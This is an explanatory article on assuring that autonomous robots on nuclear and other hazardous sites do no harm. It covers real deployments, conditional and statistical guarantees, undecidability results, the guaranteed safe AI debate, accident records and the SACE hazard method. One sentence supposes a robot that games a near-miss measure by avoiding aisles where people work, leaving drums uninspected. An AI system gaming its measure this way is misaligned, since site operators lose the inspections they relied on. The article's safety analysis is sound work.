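# Can an autonomous robot for hazardous sites be guaranteed not to do harm? Methods of assurance and their limits

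## Robots on hazardous sites and what a guarantee of no harm could mean

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, chooses what to do and acts in the physical world without a person approving each action. Engineers are developing such robots to take the place of people where they should spend as little time as possible, such as in nuclear waste stores, at chemical spills and at gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets with built-in gloves through which workers handle radioactive material. But a robot also brings a moving mass and a lot of software into a room full of material that should not be disturbed, and it must not create new dangers. Can its developer guarantee that it will do no harm?

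Whether an autonomous robot for hazardous sites can be guaranteed not to do harm depends on how much the robot decides for itself and on what "guarantee" means. Most of the evidence comes from nuclear sites, because nuclear regulators and researchers have published the most detailed attempts to answer the question.

### What the robots do in 2026, and who decides

The most visible of these machines is Spot, a four-legged robot from the American company Boston Dynamics, which works at Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England. Spot maps rooms, takes images and measures radiation. Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* describes a three-day trial in 2021 and a first deployment in a highly radioactive area in 2023/24. In March 2025 the engineering company AtkinsRéalis (2025) announced that operators had driven a Spot from outside the boundary of the licensed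 site. Sellafield Ltd now plans to move the robots from trials into routine use. Spot has only modest autonomy in this work. A person decides where it goes, and its software controls its balance and footing.

People also make the decisions when Spot takes swabs, which Sellafield's staff do hundreds of times a day to check surfaces for contamination. Early in 2026 the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield* described a trial in which software captured an operator's hand movements and turned them into commands for the robot's arm. The room held radioactive material, but blue chalk stood in for contamination on the swab.

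Sellafield has hundreds of redundant gloveboxes, some of them 60 years old, with sharp objects and contaminated pipework still inside. In July 2025 the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *RrOBO* reported that engineers had fitted a robotic arm into two active gloveboxes and completed a series of precise tasks without breaching the containment. This is good evidence that a powerful arm can work inside an old glovebox, but operators controlled the arm remotely throughout, so the result doesn't show whether software could direct one safely.

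Auto-SAS, a waste sorter for the former power station at Oldbury in south-west England, would let a machine decide how to categorise waste. Workers find mixed waste hard to separate by hand, so sites tend to send all of it down the more expensive route for intermediate-level waste. AtkinsRéalis' *NDA group launches £9.5 million partnership to revolutionise nuclear waste management* (2025) describes a system in which sensors categorise each item and robotic manipulators place it in the matching waste route. A wrong category could put an item into the wrong store. The first phase of the project runs to August 2027 in a non-radioactive environment, and a demonstration in a radioactive one would come only after that. The robotic arms on trial at Oldbury in the meantime are tele-operated, according to Government Technology's *Robotics trialled to tackle nuclear waste*.

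Outside the nuclear industry, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) reported in April 2026 on a trial in an empty shopping unit, where robots had to find their way through the building, then detect, sample and clean up contamination. Some of the vehicles were autonomous, and operators could switch them to remote control. Dstl gives no figure for how often they did, so the trial is weak evidence of how well the vehicles work without an operator.

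The best-documented case of a robot that actually worked by itself is an earlier one. *AutoInspect*, by Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues, describes a Spot robot left to inspect the hall around the Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion reactor near Oxford that had ceased operation. The deployment, which was under way in January 2024, lasted 35 days, 15 of them without interruption. TechSpot reported that the robot went out twice a day and steered around obstacles and staff. Even so, people had shaped a good part of its behaviour in advance. The team usually drives the robot round by remote control to build a map, corrects the map by hand, and gives the robot a schedule of missions. The robot also only carried out inspections, where a poor choice of route can cause trouble in fewer ways than a robot arm's poor choice of grip.

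### From remote operation to independent choice

Engineers have proposed many scales of autonomy, beginning with one for undersea vehicles in 1978, but none is generally accepted, according to the white paper *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Fisher, Dennis and colleagues, 2021). The paper matters here because three of its six authors worked at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which licenses British nuclear sites. For safety, a robot's level on such a scale is less useful than a list of the decisions it makes in place of a person.

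In remote control, the operator watches the robot directly and steers it continuously. In telecontrol, the operator does the same through cameras and other sensors, and most of the work at Sellafield is of this type. *RAICo tests digital twin robot system for nuclear work* (Salivio, 2026) describes a software layer, developed by a partnership of British nuclear organisations, that can alter the operator's command before it reaches the robot, in order to reduce operating errors. The operator still chooses the task, but the robot's movement may differ from the one commanded.

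A laser cutter at the UK's National Nuclear Laboratory shows the next stage. *Scoping Certifiable Autonomous Nuclear Robotics* (Luckcuck, 2019) describes its two modes, recorded after a workshop with the regulator and nuclear operators. In manual mode, the operator plans the cutting path. In semi-autonomous mode, the operator picks the start and end points, the software plans the path between them, and the operator can check a virtual run before the laser fires. Under supervised autonomy, the robot selects and carries out whole actions while a person watches and can take over, as the Dstl vehicles allowed. At the highest level of autonomy, which was the aim at JET, nobody approves or watches the individual actions.

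Developers commonly move along this range one decision at a time. Luckcuck, Fisher and colleagues favour this gradual approach because each stage adds only a few new decisions to check. They also suggest starting with software that recommends actions for a person to carry out, and checking that the recommendations are sound before the software controls any motors. They think remote control should stay available as a backup, but the developer then has to show that the communication link is adequately safe too.

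Automation differs from autonomy, although announcements often blur the two. An automatic vacuum cleaner follows the same path every day, while an autonomous one might decide to put off cleaning because someone in the house is asleep. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Sellafield plutonium gloveboxes pass the test* describes "fully automated" gloveboxes that are to repack more than 30,000 packages of plutonium. These are probably automatic rather than autonomous. An assessor can check such a machine by going through its programmed sequence step by step. An autonomous machine has to handle situations for which nobody wrote a sequence, so the assessor must examine how it chooses what to do.

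Luckcuck observes that an autonomous system can choose only from the actions its designers gave it. A robot vacuum cleaner may decide to recharge before it cleans the next room, but it cannot abandon cleaning to explore the outside world. This limit gives only partial protection, because ordinary actions are dangerous at the wrong moment. Luckcuck compares the problem with learning to drive, where almost any action could be unsafe and the skill lies in taking each one only when it is safe. Designers cannot solve the problem by removing the dangerous actions, because the car would then be unable to move.

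### Inside the machine

A hypothetical wheeled inspection robot weighing 25 kg patrols the aisles of a nuclear waste store, photographing drums and measuring radiation. Its assumed top speed is 1 m/s, a gentle walking pace. It is also assumed to take 0.2 s to respond to an obstacle and then brake at 1 m/s². At top speed, the robot covers 0.2 m during the delay and 0.5 m while braking (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), so it needs 0.7 m to stop.

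The robot's sensors come first in the chain. They are hardware and supply only numbers. The JET robot carried three cameras, a unit that detects acceleration and rotation, and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

Perception software turns the numbers into a description of the surroundings, including where the robot is. In Staniaszek and colleagues' system, one program estimates how far the robot has moved by combining leg motion, inertial readings and lidar. Small errors build up, and even very accurate systems drift by about a metre for every kilometre travelled, so a second program corrects the estimate by matching what the lidar detects against the stored map. Engineers write the code for this sort of geometry by hand, but they usually use a neural network to recognise objects and features such as a person, a drum or a patch of rust. A neural network is a program whose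 behaviour comes from adjusting a great many internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of example images, so nobody writes its rules and often nobody can state them afterwards.

The planner uses that description to decide what the robot should do. At JET, it worked on a graph, a set of labelled places joined by permitted routes, and a scheduler chose which mission to run and when. Another common design is a list of guarded actions, which the robot takes only under set conditions. For example, it returns to the charger if the battery is below a set level and the route is clear. People write both kinds of planner by hand, and other people can read them. A developer can also train a planner from data, which may make it more flexible but will make it harder to predict.

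Many times a second, the controller compares the robot's position with the plan and sets the wheel speeds to correct any error. Engineers traditionally derive the controller from equations for the robot's motion, although some developers now use neural networks here too. Finally, the motors and brakes apply the force that moves or stops the robot.

A developer can usually promise more about a robot's programmed parts than about its learned ones. An engineer can inspect a written rule and sometimes prove things about it, but often has to rely on measuring how a trained network behaves. Luckcuck, Fisher and colleagues therefore advise developers to use opaque learned components only for the jobs that need them, and never to connect a learned classifier directly to the motors without a simpler, more analysable component to check its output. A network on the example robot might classify a crouching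 worker as a drum, and the danger of that mistake depends almost entirely on how the rest of the robot responds.

### What counts as harm

For a robot on a hazardous site, harm means injury to people, damage to the plant or its containment, or a release of dangerous material into the environment. The robot's actions can cause any of these. A robot arm hitting the wall of a glovebox is more serious than a person's hand hitting it because, as participants in Luckcuck's workshop pointed out, containment was designed with human strength in mind.

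A robot can also cause harm by failing to act. The inspection robot might pass a corroded drum without raising an alarm, and the drum might leak a month later. Or the robot might break down halfway along an aisle, and somebody may have to walk into the radiation to fetch it. Workshop participants noted more than once that a failed robot brings people back to the hazard it was meant to keep them away from, and that its failure may have made the site more dangerous. A definition of harm that counted only collisions would miss both cases, and would class a robot that never moved as safe.

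Luckcuck, Fisher and colleagues also ask developers to assess "ethical hazards", such as monitoring equipment that comes to be used for surveillance of the workforce. Those concerns are real, but a guarantee about the robot's physical behaviour does not address them. They call for consultation with the workers and rules about data.

### Three kinds of promise

An absolute guarantee is a promise that the robot cannot cause any harm in any circumstances. For the example it would read: "This robot will never injure anyone, damage the store or contribute to a release, whatever happens." That sounds like something no careful engineer would sign, since it covers circumstances nobody has thought of, but serious documents come close to asking for it. The white paper would let people near a robot, whether remote-controlled or autonomous, only once developers have demonstrated that it cannot harm them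 "under any circumstance, including failures". Elsewhere it asks only for systems that are "adequately safe", which is hard to reconcile with the stricter demand. A robot too light and slow to hurt anybody could perhaps meet that demand, but a 25 kg robot moving at walking pace is not obviously light and slow enough. In any case, the rule covers only people close to the robot, so meeting it would not amount to an absolute guarantee.

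A conditional guarantee is a proof that a stated harm cannot occur as long as listed assumptions hold. In the example, the guarantee could be: "If the robot travels at no more than 1 m/s, detects every stationary object while it is still more than 0.7 m ahead, responds within 0.2 s and brakes at 1 m/s² or better, it cannot drive into a stationary object." The proof no longer applies if any of these assumptions fails. For instance, a wet floor that halves the braking increases the stopping distance from 0.7 m to 1.2 m. The guarantee also covers only driving into stationary objects and does not address the danger from the corroded drum.

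A statistical claim sets an upper limit on the failure rate, with a stated level of confidence. For the example, again with assumed figures, the claim could be "We are 95% confident that the robot fails to detect a person standing in its path on fewer than one approach in 10,000." The 95% describes the strength of the evidence. If the true failure rate were one in 10,000 or worse, test results this good would occur no more than 5% of the time. Failures are still expected under such a claim, and it holds only to the extent that the approaches tested resembled those in the store, with the same lighting and protective suits.

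In practice a developer needs both of the weaker promises, because each covers something the other does not. The conditional guarantee above proves that the robot stops if it detects the object, but not that it will detect it. Detection depends on sensors and perhaps a neural network, for which measured failure rates may be the best evidence available. Neither promise is much use to a site until someone combines them in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given place.

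### Building it right, and building the right thing

Two kinds of checking support a guarantee that a robot will do no harm, and engineers mention them together so often that the difference tends to get lost. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification, and its assumptions about the world, suit the real job.

Suppose the specification requires the example robot to stop within 0.7 m from top speed. Engineers can verify this by analysing the control program and measuring the brakes on the actual floor, and the robot may pass every time. But if a worker walks towards it at 1.5 m/s, the worker covers 1.8 m in the 1.2 s the robot takes to stop. The robot must therefore react when they are at least 2.5 m apart to be stationary before they meet. A robot that waits until the worker is 0.7 m away will hit the worker while still meeting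 its specification. Verification alone would not have caught this, because the specification wrongly assumes that obstacles stand still.

Validation can also become out of date when a robot's environment changes. The inside of a fusion reactor warps under heat and force, and Luckcuck's workshop considered what this would mean for a robot arm that relies on a map of the vessel. A map that was accurate when the engineers made it would become wrong, and the arm could hit the wall even though its planning software had not changed and still worked exactly as verified.

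## Why an absolute guarantee is out of reach

Four arguments count against an absolute guarantee. They are based on what useful machines can do, the theory of computation, the gap between a proof and the real world, and the difficulty of defining harm. Some are much stronger than others, and each has a reply that a developer can use to judge how much of the guarantee is still worth offering.

### Useful work and the power to do damage

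To be useful on a hazardous site, a robot has to move and take up space, and it often has to push, lift or carry things. It can also do these things at the wrong time or in the wrong place, and sometimes that will cause harm. Any guarantee that a useful robot cannot cause harm is therefore false.

This is easy to accept for the 25 kg example robot. At its assumed top speed of 1 m/s, it has 12.5 joules of kinetic energy (half the mass times the speed squared). That is about as much as it would gain by falling 5 cm, and enough to hurt someone's foot.

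Even a robot too light and soft to hurt anyone by hitting them can do harm. Suppose it weighs 0.5 kg, has a foam body and moves at 0.1 m/s. Its kinetic energy is then only 0.0025 joules, but it can still roll through a spill and carry contamination into a clean corridor. It can break down in a narrow doorway just before an evacuation, where people may trip over it or lose time moving it. It can also miss the corroded drum that its operators sent it to find.

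A drone for inspecting underground mines is a real example of the same problem. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) includes it as a case study. The drone's hazards include flying too close to surfaces, hitting the mine's infrastructure and, in the worst case, starting a fire or an explosion. The damage from an explosion has little to do with the drone's weight.

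The best reply is that "some harm" may be very small, and that designers can rule out particular harms altogether. The foam robot cannot crush a hand, and a robot on a tether too short to reach the door cannot block it. These guarantees are valuable because they hold even if every line of the software is wrong. They also limit what a robot can do, since the tethered robot cannot inspect the corridor beyond the door. A designer who tried to remove every possible harm this way would end up with a machine that does nothing, and the drum would leak. The argument therefore rules out an absolute guarantee, but not guarantees against particular harms.

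### No procedure can check every program

Computer science rules out a tool that could examine any robot's software and determine, without error, whether it would ever cause harm. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever. This is known as the halting problem. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own text and then does the opposite of what it predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

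*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) extended the result from whether a program finishes to whether it causes harm. The paper is about superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human, but its central proof applies to programs in general and goes as follows.

1. Suppose that someone has a procedure called Harm. It takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly determines whether running the program on that input will harm people.
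2. Pick any program T and any input I. The aim is to find out whether T finishes when it runs on I.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm. It first runs T on I inside the computer, where T cannot affect anything outside, and then carries out a short routine that harms someone.
4. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if T finishes. It therefore harms someone exactly when T finishes on I.
5. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer also settles whether T finishes. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

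The same construction works for a robot. Its software could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and drive the robot into the drum rack if it finds one. Anyone who could predict whether the robot will ever hit the rack would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on since 1742.

Rice's theorem extends the result to any yes-or-no question about what a program does (as opposed to how its code is written), provided that the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether an agent ever acts outside its set of safe actions, which is close to what a site's operators would want to know about a robot.

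But a robot developer has to judge only one program, not every possible program, and can write it so that it is easy to analyse. A checking tool may also answer "cannot tell", in which case the developer can try a simpler program. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, works for restricted kinds of program and has been used in applications such as train scheduling. They reject it for superintelligence because they think a machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty could not work within those restrictions. That reason doesn't apply to an inspection robot, which has a much smaller job.

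Melo and colleagues describe how the restricted approach could work. Developers start with a finite set of components proven to have a property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, so they can build an unlimited number of systems with that property. They also mention a less demanding method, in which a filter checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. For the example robot, the default might be to brake. However, the filter can only be as reliable as its test for acceptable outputs, and braking must be harmless whenever the filter triggers it.

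A system that can be checked in principle may still be impractical to check. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations and always finishes, so an examiner could in theory try every input. But for a greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, the number of possible inputs has more than 24,000 digits. A robot also makes its decisions in a loop, and Melo and colleagues warn in an earlier version of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) that a loop can destroy a guarantee that held for a single output. They suggest a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. On a patrol robot, this could be a timer that ends the mission.

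For a robot developer, this is the weakest of the four arguments. It rules out a universal safety checker, but a site doesn't need one to approve a single robot, and a proof about a particular program may still be possible. The argument also gives developers a strong reason to keep the software simple.

### A proof concerns a description

Even if a developer proves that a simple program is safe, the proof applies only to things with exact definitions, such as the program's text or a set of equations for the robot's motion. The floor, the tyres and the people in the store have no exact definitions, so the proof must rely on a description of them that somebody wrote. Engineers need measurements to establish that the description is right, and they can measure only some places at some times. The real robot may therefore cause a harm that the proof correctly rules out for the described robot.

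An ordinary modification can cause the mismatch. Suppose someone bolts a 5 kg radiation detector onto the example robot. If the motors can supply only the same braking force as before, the deceleration falls from 1 m/s² to about 0.83 m/s², and the robot needs 0.8 m to stop instead of 0.7 m. The software has not changed and the proof contains no mistake, but the proof assumes a mass of 25 kg, and the robot now has a mass of 30 kg.

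In another case study, Farrell and colleagues found this kind of gap in practice with a robotic arm for capturing debris in orbit. They wrote 20 requirements, such as avoiding collisions and touching the target in the right place, and checked the system both by proof and with monitors during operation. They ran it in simulation and on a physical testbed, and found that some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limitations of the hardware.

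A developer can reply that the description need not be exact as long as it errs on the safe side. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) calls such a description a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything the real system might do and perhaps more. For example, a model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct even if no one knows the exact temperature. Similarly, the developer of the example robot could assume only that the brakes achieve a deceleration of at least 0.5 m/s². The proof would then use the wet-floor stopping distance of 1.2 m everywhere, and would still hold with the extra detector.

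Careful engineers already make such pessimistic assumptions, which cover a lot of ordinary variation. But if the developer also allows for a patch of oil on which the robot brakes at 0.2 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 2.7 m, which is awkward in an aisle lined with drums. Somebody has to decide, outside the proof, which conditions are too unlikely to allow for. Pessimistic assumptions therefore make the gap between the description and the store smaller and easier to see, but do not close it.

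### Nobody can list every harm, and duties conflict

A guarantee against all harm needs a definition of harm, which even a perfect description of the store would not provide. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) seek strong guarantees for AI but call harm a vague predicate, because people disagree in borderline cases about whether somebody has come to harm. A developer can replace the definition with a list of harms, but cannot know that the list is complete.

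The duties on the list can also conflict. The first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which Alfonseca and colleagues discuss, forbids a robot to injure a person or to let a person come to harm through inaction. Suppose a worker has collapsed at the far end of an aisle, and the example robot is between the worker and the rescuers. Its rules require it to stop when people are near, so when the rescuers run towards it, it stops and blocks the aisle. If it moves, it may hit one of them, but staying there delays help. Better software cannot remove this conflict, because the requirements themselves conflict.

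Developers often use something measurable to stand in for harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that normally correlates with harm may stop doing so once a system optimises for the measure, an effect known as Goodhart's law. A robot that learns to keep near misses low, for instance, might stop entering the aisles where people work, leaving the drums there uninspected.

One reply is that engineers can prevent a collision without defining harm. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a requirement is sometimes easier to state for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can write down exactly what it means for a car's software to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but engineers can state that the car must not hit one. Engineers can also settle conflicts between duties in advance. Dalrymple and colleagues' sketch of a self-driving car does this with a "rulebook", in which some rules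 take priority over others. A nuclear site might decide that once the evacuation alarm sounds, clearing the way takes priority over standing still, and have the robot back slowly into the nearest bay.

An assessor could check that the robot obeys such a rule, but the site's operator would still be accepting a small risk that the robot hits somebody in return for a quicker rescue. Ranking the duties means accepting that the robot may sometimes cause the lesser harm, which an absolute guarantee would rule out.

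### The case for guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious attempt to get strong guarantees despite these difficulties is a research programme called guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set it out in 2024. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a safety-critical AI system, and that above some level of risk its developers should have to supply a quantitative guarantee.

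Their approach has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. Steve Omohundro, one of the 17, explained in a comment on Ammann's reply how this could work with an AI too complicated to analyse. The AI must supply a proof with each solution it proposes, and a "gatekeeper" lets the solution take effect only if the proof is valid. The gatekeeper can be simple because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

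For the example robot, the world model could contain the floor plan, the braking figures and the assumption that a worker may walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach to human behaviour, which requires the verifier to cover every movement the model allows rather than rely on a prediction. The specification could be that the robot is never moving when it touches a person. At 2 m/s the safe separation rises from 2.5 m to 3.1 m, so the verifier would have to show that the robot brakes whenever a person comes within 3.1 m.

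Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on a scale. The highest grade of specification encodes everything people might want in every context, and the highest grade of world model is a guarantee that holds in all possible worlds. Together these would amount to something like an absolute guarantee, but the group doesn't claim that a whole robot could have one. They think the highest grade of world model may suit a sensor but not social behaviour, and they accept different grades within one system. Their sketch of a household robot includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans" as a requirement, but it only lists the components needed, without defining harm or giving a proof.

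They also give a formula for the effect of errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real system meets the specification. If the example robot makes ten decisions a second, and the model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each, the formula gives a minimum of about 96.5% for one hour (36,000 decisions) and 42% for 24 hours. The true probability would probably be much higher, because most errors in a model lead to no harm. Even so, unless the developer has very good evidence about the model, a flawless proof can support only a modest guarantee for a day's work.

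### Criticism, replies and results

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to fully specified systems of rules and symbols, and that the physical world can rarely be described that way. He expects guarantees to cover, at best, rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour over short periods. He cites the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, for which engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. They proved nothing about the landing itself, and a short circuit or a defective transistor could still have made the software fail.

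Dickson also thinks the programme's advocates promise failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that this is inaccurate, since the specification may allow some probability of harm. Ammann, another of the 17, also denies that the programme promises "100% safety". Dickson objects that a proof would need complete data about the initial state of the world. Ammann answers that only exact predictions need this, and that it is often enough to know that some quantity will stay below a limit.

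Her example of a workable model is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which its developers trained entirely in simulation. They found the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat hardest to model, and handled it by adding three springs to the simulation. The resulting model was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But Ammann concedes that the model had no certified limit on its error, so the example is evidence that simple models can be useful, but little evidence that they can support a guarantee.

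Ammann's reply is stronger on short periods. A system can run an advanced controller as long as a simpler backup could still recover from whatever the advanced one does next, so the proof has to cover only a short time ahead. For the example robot, that would be the next second or two. This assumes that a stationary robot is safe, which was not true in the aisle with the rescuers.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds attacked the more ambitious proposals, including those that depend on modelling biology, which he thought might take a thousand years of progress. A comment on Ammann's reply, apparently also by him, called the programme "vaporware". The commenter complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood settings when discussing feasibility, but about AI in general when discussing importance. The commenter also argued that monitoring a system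 in operation would be pointless if its safety were guaranteed. The complaint about shifting scope has some merit, but the argument about monitoring applies only to an absolute guarantee, because a monitor can detect when some of the assumptions behind a conditional guarantee fail.

Ammann herself thinks the programme suits settings that are scientifically well understood and not chaotic, and is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. A nuclear store with a fixed layout and a known floor fits the first description quite well, but only while no workers are inside.

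In early 2025 even a defender of the programme agreed, in the same discussion, that there were no compelling demonstrations yet, and pointed to projects funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and others as the coming tests. Ammann expected progress in AI to help, and noted that the success rate of automated provers on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in the preceding year. Better provers make the verifier's job easier, but they cannot measure how slippery a floor is. She also expected AI assistants to help experts write world models, which people would then audit.

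In May 2025, Melo and colleagues reached the same conclusion as the programme's advocates about building systems from proven parts, though their argument was theoretical and involved no experiments. In June 2026, Farrell and colleagues judged the practice more harshly, describing the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. Their report, which grew out of a workshop of 30 participants two years earlier, lists unpredictable physical environments and black-box components among the difficulties.

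### The promises that remain

A conditional guarantee is still possible, because it does not depend on anything the four arguments rule out. It covers one specified harm, so it needs no general definition of harm. It applies to one program, which the developer can keep simple enough to analyse. It also lists its assumptions about the world, so that other people can question them and look for signs that they have failed. How often the assumptions hold has to be measured, so the guarantee must be accompanied by a statistical claim.

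The developer of the example robot could promise that it will not be moving when it touches a person, as long as nobody in the store moves faster than 2 m/s, the sensors detect everyone within 3.1 m, and the robot responds and brakes as assumed. The developer would also have to state how often those conditions are likely to fail and how strong the evidence is. The promise does not cover the evacuation, the spill or the corroded drum, each of which would need its own argument.

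## Listing the ways the robot could cause harm and setting targets

A conditional guarantee covers one stated harm, so the harms the robot might cause have to be listed before a developer can offer any guarantees. In hazard analysis, engineers look for situations in which the robot could do harm, judge how bad each would be, and set a target for how rare it must be. Any harm left off the list has no target and isn't covered by a guarantee.

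### What workplace robots have already done

Accident records are the easiest place to start listing harms. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national census of fatal work injuries and found 41 deaths, 34 involving stationary robots and seven involving mobile ones. In 32 cases the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance, commonly while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Layne also describes an automatic forklift that restarted and crushed a worker who was trying to remove debris from it.

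Injuries are far more common and varied than deaths. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, examined 1,076 claims, only one of them for a death. Contact with objects and equipment caused 58% of the claims. Overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts, caused another 21%. Falls, slips and trips made up 11% of the claims but 30% of the cost. In 202 claims, nearly a fifth, the robot had no power at the time, so a proof about its software would probably have made no difference.

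Only 64 of the Ohio claims involved mobile robots. In one, a worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) covers more serious accidents, which employers reported to the US safety regulator between 2015 and 2022. Mobile robots caused 23 of the 77 accidents, and the typical injury was a broken leg or foot. That injury is plausible for the example robot, which is low, weighs 25 kg and moves at walking pace.

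The number of Ohio claims fell by 51% over the period, and Suresh and colleagues think new safety standards may have helped, but the claims alone can't give an injury rate because they don't show how many robots were in use or how long people spent near them. The records also come mostly from factories. In Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019, of which 355 were in manufacturing. Very few of the machines chose their own actions. Only 34 of the Ohio claims definitely involved an autonomous or automatic robot, and each claim describes the accident in one to three sentences, which is rarely enough to tell whether the robot made a bad decision.

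Even so, the records suggest hazards that a designer of navigation software could easily forget. A technician might clear grit from a wheel with the power on, a worker might trip over the parked robot, and someone will have to lift the 25 kg robot into a van. But an injury record would never include a corroded drum that the robot failed to report. To find harms like that, developers need a method that examines the robot's own choices.

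### Working through the robot's decisions

The University of York publishes one such method, called SACE. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) set out its eight stages, from describing the robot's job to verifying the finished system, in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. The first version appeared in 2022 and the current one in July 2026. Developers use SACE alongside ordinary safety engineering, which is still needed for hazards such as battery fires and sharp edges. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues also hold, in *The Safety of Autonomy*, that existing safety processes remain valid for autonomous systems but need additions, especially where machine learning handles perception or decisions.

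The developer starts by stating what the robot does by itself and what people do for it. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office delivery robot that relies on a person to load and unload its packages. For the inspection robot, the developer could state that it drives, photographs drums and measures radiation, while a person opens the store's doors.

The developer next defines the operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks for which it will argue that the robot is safe. It is hard to decide how much detail to include. "Door" is too vague, for example, because a lidar may not detect a translucent one, so the developer has to specify the material. In the nuclear store, the developer may also have to specify whether drums are wrapped in clear plastic. But the detail quickly becomes unmanageable. Six features of the store with four possible values each already give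 4,096 combinations to consider. The developer also has to include things unrelated to the robot's task, such as a ladder that a contractor has left in the aisle.

The developer then writes out operating scenarios, which are sequences of events such as "the robot follows its route past a row of drums", and breaks each into steps. At some steps the robot needs an answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether anything is in its way. At others, called decision points, it has to choose what to do, and the analyst lists every option. For example, when there is an object ahead, the robot could carry on at the same speed, slow down, steer round the object, or stop and wait.

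The analyst compares each option with what is really there and with what the robot believes is there. The table below does this for the example robot, where the question is whether a worker is standing in the aisle. It includes only two of the four options to keep it short.

| What is in the aisle | What the robot believes | If it carries on | If it stops and waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker | A worker | It may hit the worker | Safe, unless it blocks the way out |
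| A worker | Nothing | It may hit the worker | It has no reason to choose this |
| Nothing | A worker | No harm | Drums go uninspected, and somebody may have to fetch the robot |
| Nothing | Nothing | No harm | It has no reason to choose this |

The second row is the obvious danger, but the first also matters because a robot can detect a worker correctly and still make the wrong choice. The third is easy to overlook because a needless stop seems cautious. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that brakes at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there, causing another car to run into the back of it.

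The developer uses the table to write each hazardous scenario in a fixed form that gives the robot's activity, the state of its surroundings and its decision. One such scenario is "The robot is following its route, a worker is in the aisle, and the robot keeps its speed and direction." Hawkins and colleagues leave out the robot's belief because they treat it only as a possible cause. A dirty lens, a neural network that classifies the worker as a drum or a mistake in the planner could each lead to this scenario, and a protection that prevents the collision works whichever of them is the cause.

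The analyst can use the same procedure to find harm caused by inaction, provided that doing nothing is treated as an option. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an insulin pump that correctly detects a rise in blood sugar but leaves the dose unchanged. The inspection robot reaches a decision point after every photograph, when it either raises an alarm or moves on. If it moves on from a corroded drum, the drum may leak, and if it raises a false alarm, somebody may enter the store and receive an unnecessary radiation dose.

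The analyst also rates how severe each outcome would be and identifies what could make it worse. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a robot moving through a building might bruise an adult but break a small child's bones, and that a wet floor could make it hit them faster. There are no children in a nuclear store, but a robot there might hit someone on a ladder and make them fall.

In the third stage, the developer turns each hazardous scenario into safety requirements. These describe the behaviour of the whole robot as seen from outside, because a requirement on the brakes alone would not prevent harm if the robot never applied them. The developer may also define a reduced operating domain, a narrower set of conditions to which the robot restricts itself when something fails. For example, if dust cuts the distance at which the example robot can detect a person from 3.1 m to 1.5 m, the robot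 must slow from 1 m/s to about 0.45 m/s so that it can still stop before it meets someone walking towards it at 2 m/s.

### A trial on a robotic glovebox

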